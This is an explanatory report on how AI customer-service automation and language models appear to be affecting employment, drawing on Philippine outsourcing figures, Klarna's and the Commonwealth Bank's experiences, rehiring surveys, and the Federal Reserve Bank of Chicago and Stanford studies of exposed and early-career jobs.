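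Few of the people who leave call centres in middle-income countries get better jobs. Only 10.8 per cent of those who move go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. These figures come from the industry's own association (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers—group*) and include office work other than answering customers. But growth in one country is compatible with a global fall, especially if firms are moving work there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may encourage such moves,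 because companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

The Philippine industry has also lowered its expectations. Outsourcing as a whole employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025 and had planned to employ 2.5 million by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The old target may simply have been too ambitious. The Straits Times calculates that it required growth of 9.6 per cent a year, while the new one requires about 4 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent of 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also be holding back hiring. Still, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows. In *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026), the outgoing head of the industry's main association says that its strategy no longer centres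 on adding staff.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

The best-known company to have replaced service staff is Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay later. Its chatbot, built with OpenAI, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in early 2024, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That was about two thirds of Klarna's service chats, and Klarna said it equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. By late 2025 the company had raised that figure to 853 and said the chatbot had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reports. These are Klarna's own estimates, and they may be too high if the chatbot mostly gets easy questions, which a person would also answer quickly.

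Klarna's staff fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Not all of this decline can be attributed to the chatbot, because Klarna outsources customer service work (Fortune, 2024). Many of the agents it no longer needed probably worked for contractors, so their jobs would have disappeared from those companies' headcounts, not Klarna's.

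In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that using the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far (Bussewitz, 2026). But he denied that the project had failed and said Klarna was giving AI more service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Both can be true, since a company can automate more of its chats and still hire people for customers who insist on talking to a person.

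The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more clearly. It had planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing AI customer service, but Huxiu reports that it withdrew the cuts because calls to its staff rose instead of falling. Grading the AI's answers one at a time might not have revealed this problem, because a customer can get a reasonable answer and still call the bank if that answer doesn't settle the matter.

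Surveys suggest that such reversals are common. Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff recently involved in layoffs. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6 per cent had since refilled more than half of those jobs, and 54.6 per cent said the cuts had not been worth it because AI needed more supervision than expected. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that 32 per cent of companies that had eliminated posts because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Both firms earn money from people changing jobs. Rehiring also does not always restore the old job; Huxiu describes one employee who returned six weeks after dismissal on 40 per cent less pay.

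Layoff announcements are even weaker evidence, because only the employer's statement links them to AI. Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger announced AI-related job cuts in 2026. According to Bussewitz, such cuts include jobs that companies eliminate to free up money for AI. Companies can make those cuts without AI taking over the work. Announcements can also leave AI's role unclear. H&M said in February 2026 it would lay off 181 people at a customer service centre in Chicago, but Broady and colleagues note that it did not specifically give AI as the reason.

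### Risk scores and employment from 2019 to 2024

In a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues checked whether jobs that researchers considered easy to automate had shrunk. They used Frey and Osborne's 2013 risk estimates and a newer score that Microsoft researchers based on 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant in 2024. An occupation scores high on the newer measure if people successfully use AI for a large share of its activities. Broady and colleagues took the occupations with the highest and lowest Copilot scores, matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's estimates, and looked up official employment and wage figures.

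| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–24 | Change in wages, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Copilot scores | +4% | +22% |
| Lowest Copilot scores | −1% | +25% |
| High risk (Frey and Osborne) | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk | +8% | +22% |

Jobs that suit today's AI grew, while jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated as at risk of automation shrank. The wage rises were smaller in real terms, because American consumer prices rose by more than 20 per cent over the period.

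The averages for the three risk groups weight every occupation equally, so fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent, count as much as the millions of customer service representatives. Without fashion and other models, the high-risk group would have shrunk by about 6 per cent, the same as the moderate group. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 per cent. The number of customer service representatives, whom Frey and Osborne had placed in the middle of the risk range, fell by 7 per cent, even though their Copilot score is among the highest.

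Broady and colleagues do not separate the effect of AI from other causes, or claim to. The pandemic disrupted employment early in the period, and roughly half of the growth in the jobs with high Copilot scores came before 2023, when few firms used language models. The data also end in 2024, before agents could do many long tasks. Employment in the high-scoring jobs fell slightly that year, from 8.66 to 8.62 million, but a single small fall could have many causes.

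### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study updated in August 2026, provides more recent data. It uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms present in the data throughout. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and tracks employment by age within each group.

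The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap.

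Employers have caused this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, which suggests that few are losing jobs they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate jobs where people mostly hand tasks to the model from jobs where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the jobs where people mostly hand over tasks.

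Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. Central banks raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which may have hurt technology and finance firms that employ many people in exposed jobs. To test this, the researchers rated how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and compared occupations with similar sensitivity. They did the same for remote work and for the share of workers with degrees. The table shows how much worse young people's employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

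| What the comparison holds constant | Gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The timing is also evidence against them, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The same researchers had examined this timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

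Education is a bigger problem, because allowing for it halves the gap, and the last two figures in the table are then no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Employers may have cut back on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove some of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence that AI is the cause.

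Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They warn that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt it. If growing firms adopt AI sooner, for example, AI will appear to create jobs.

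In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab saw no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. This is good evidence against mass unemployment from AI so far, but it hardly conflicts with the Stanford result. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the Stanford sample, and only 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If employment of young workers in those groups had kept pace, total employment in the sample would be only about 1 per cent higher, a difference that a comparison of the whole workforce could easily miss. Such a comparison also cannot show what caused the young workers' gap, since something other than AI could have produced it or hidden part of it.

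### Managers and executives

The figures for managers show no sign of replacement, although they are much less detailed. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), an earlier version of the Stanford study counted management among the jobs where people mostly work with AI, and employment in those jobs grew strongly. The 70 occupations that Broady and colleagues compared exclude chief executives but include management analysts, who advise companies on how to run themselves. The number of management analysts rose by 26 per cent.

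Headcount is a particularly poor measure of how far chief executives' work has been automated. A company normally has one chief executive whether AI does none of the work or most of it, so the number of chief executives depends mainly on the number of companies. To measure AI's share of the job, researchers would need to know whether people or AI prepare the decisions and how often the executive changes the AI's recommendations.

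Supervisors are easier to count, but a fall in their numbers would be hard to interpret. Suppose a call centre has one supervisor for every 15 agents. If AI assistance cuts the number of agents from 1,000 to 870, the centre needs 58 supervisors instead of 67, even though AI has taken over none of the supervisors' work.

Few organisations appear to have given a model formal authority. Examples include SKAI, on the board of Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, and Luna, at Andon Labs' shop. There are too few such cases to show up in national employment figures.

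### Why headcount lags behind capability

Employers can automate a lot of work without dismissing anyone if they stop replacing the people who leave. Between 30 and 45 per cent of agents in American contact centres leave each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), so a centre with 1,000 agents that stops hiring could have 700 or fewer a year later. In a survey described by Outsource Accelerator, half of customer service leaders had paused hiring or planned to do so within 18 months.

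Klarna shows how far a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Fortune (2026) reports that it loses about 20 per cent of its staff a year. At that rate, three years without hiring would reduce its staff from 5,527 to about 2,830, close to the actual figure of 2,907. This policy mostly hurts people the company never hires, who do not appear in layoff counts. This fits the Stanford finding that young workers are affected first.

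Before a firm can safely freeze hiring, it has to choose a model, connect it to its records and test it, and the freeze then takes time to reduce headcount. Employment figures therefore partly reflect decisions about older models. The Stanford data end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

Even up-to-date figures alone could not show what AI can do. A firm may keep staff whom a model could replace, because its customers want to talk to people or a regulator requires human staff. It may also cut staff whom a model can't replace, as the Commonwealth Bank nearly did. And if AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises.

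Technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Predicting AI job exposure* that exposure scores cannot predict what will happen to a job. His main example is accountancy, which companies have been automating for a century with calculating machines, databases and spreadsheets. In the late 1970s, the first popular spreadsheet program let accountants finish month-long projects in a few days, yet the number of accountants kept growing. New accounting rules created some of the extra work, but cheaper analysis also led businesses to ask for more of it, and for different kinds.

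A job can also suffer from a technology that barely affects its tasks. The internet did not greatly change what makes a good journalist, but it destroyed the local advertising monopolies that paid American journalists' salaries. In 2005, taxi drivers would not have scored high on a list of jobs exposed to smartphones, but Uber later used smartphones to compete with them. Evans also doubts that anyone can describe a job fully enough to score its exposure, for much the same reason that programmers once failed to write rules for recognising a cat.

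The Stanford data partly support him. Early-career employment grew in about 60 per cent of the least exposed occupations but only about 30 per cent of the most exposed, so the scores have some predictive value. But anyone who used the scores alone to predict that a highly exposed occupation would employ fewer young people would have been wrong almost a third of the time. The scores are also little help in predicting employment among experienced workers, which grew in exposed and unexposed jobs alike.

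Call centres may be more predictable than accountancy, because making calls cheaper to answer does not necessarily lead to more calls. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls is roughly fixed. It puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and a few cents with AI. Since employers could save so much, the fact that most agents still have jobs is some evidence that AI could not yet replace them, which is the post's main explanation. The post also mentions that many customers strongly prefer dealing with people, which a better model might not change.

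A more direct measure of automation than headcount would be the share of cases that AI closes without a person and that customers do not reopen. Klarna's figure of two thirds of chats comes closer to this, but it does not show how many of those customers got in touch again. At the Commonwealth Bank, calls to staff rose after the AI arrived, which a count of the AI's conversations would not have shown.
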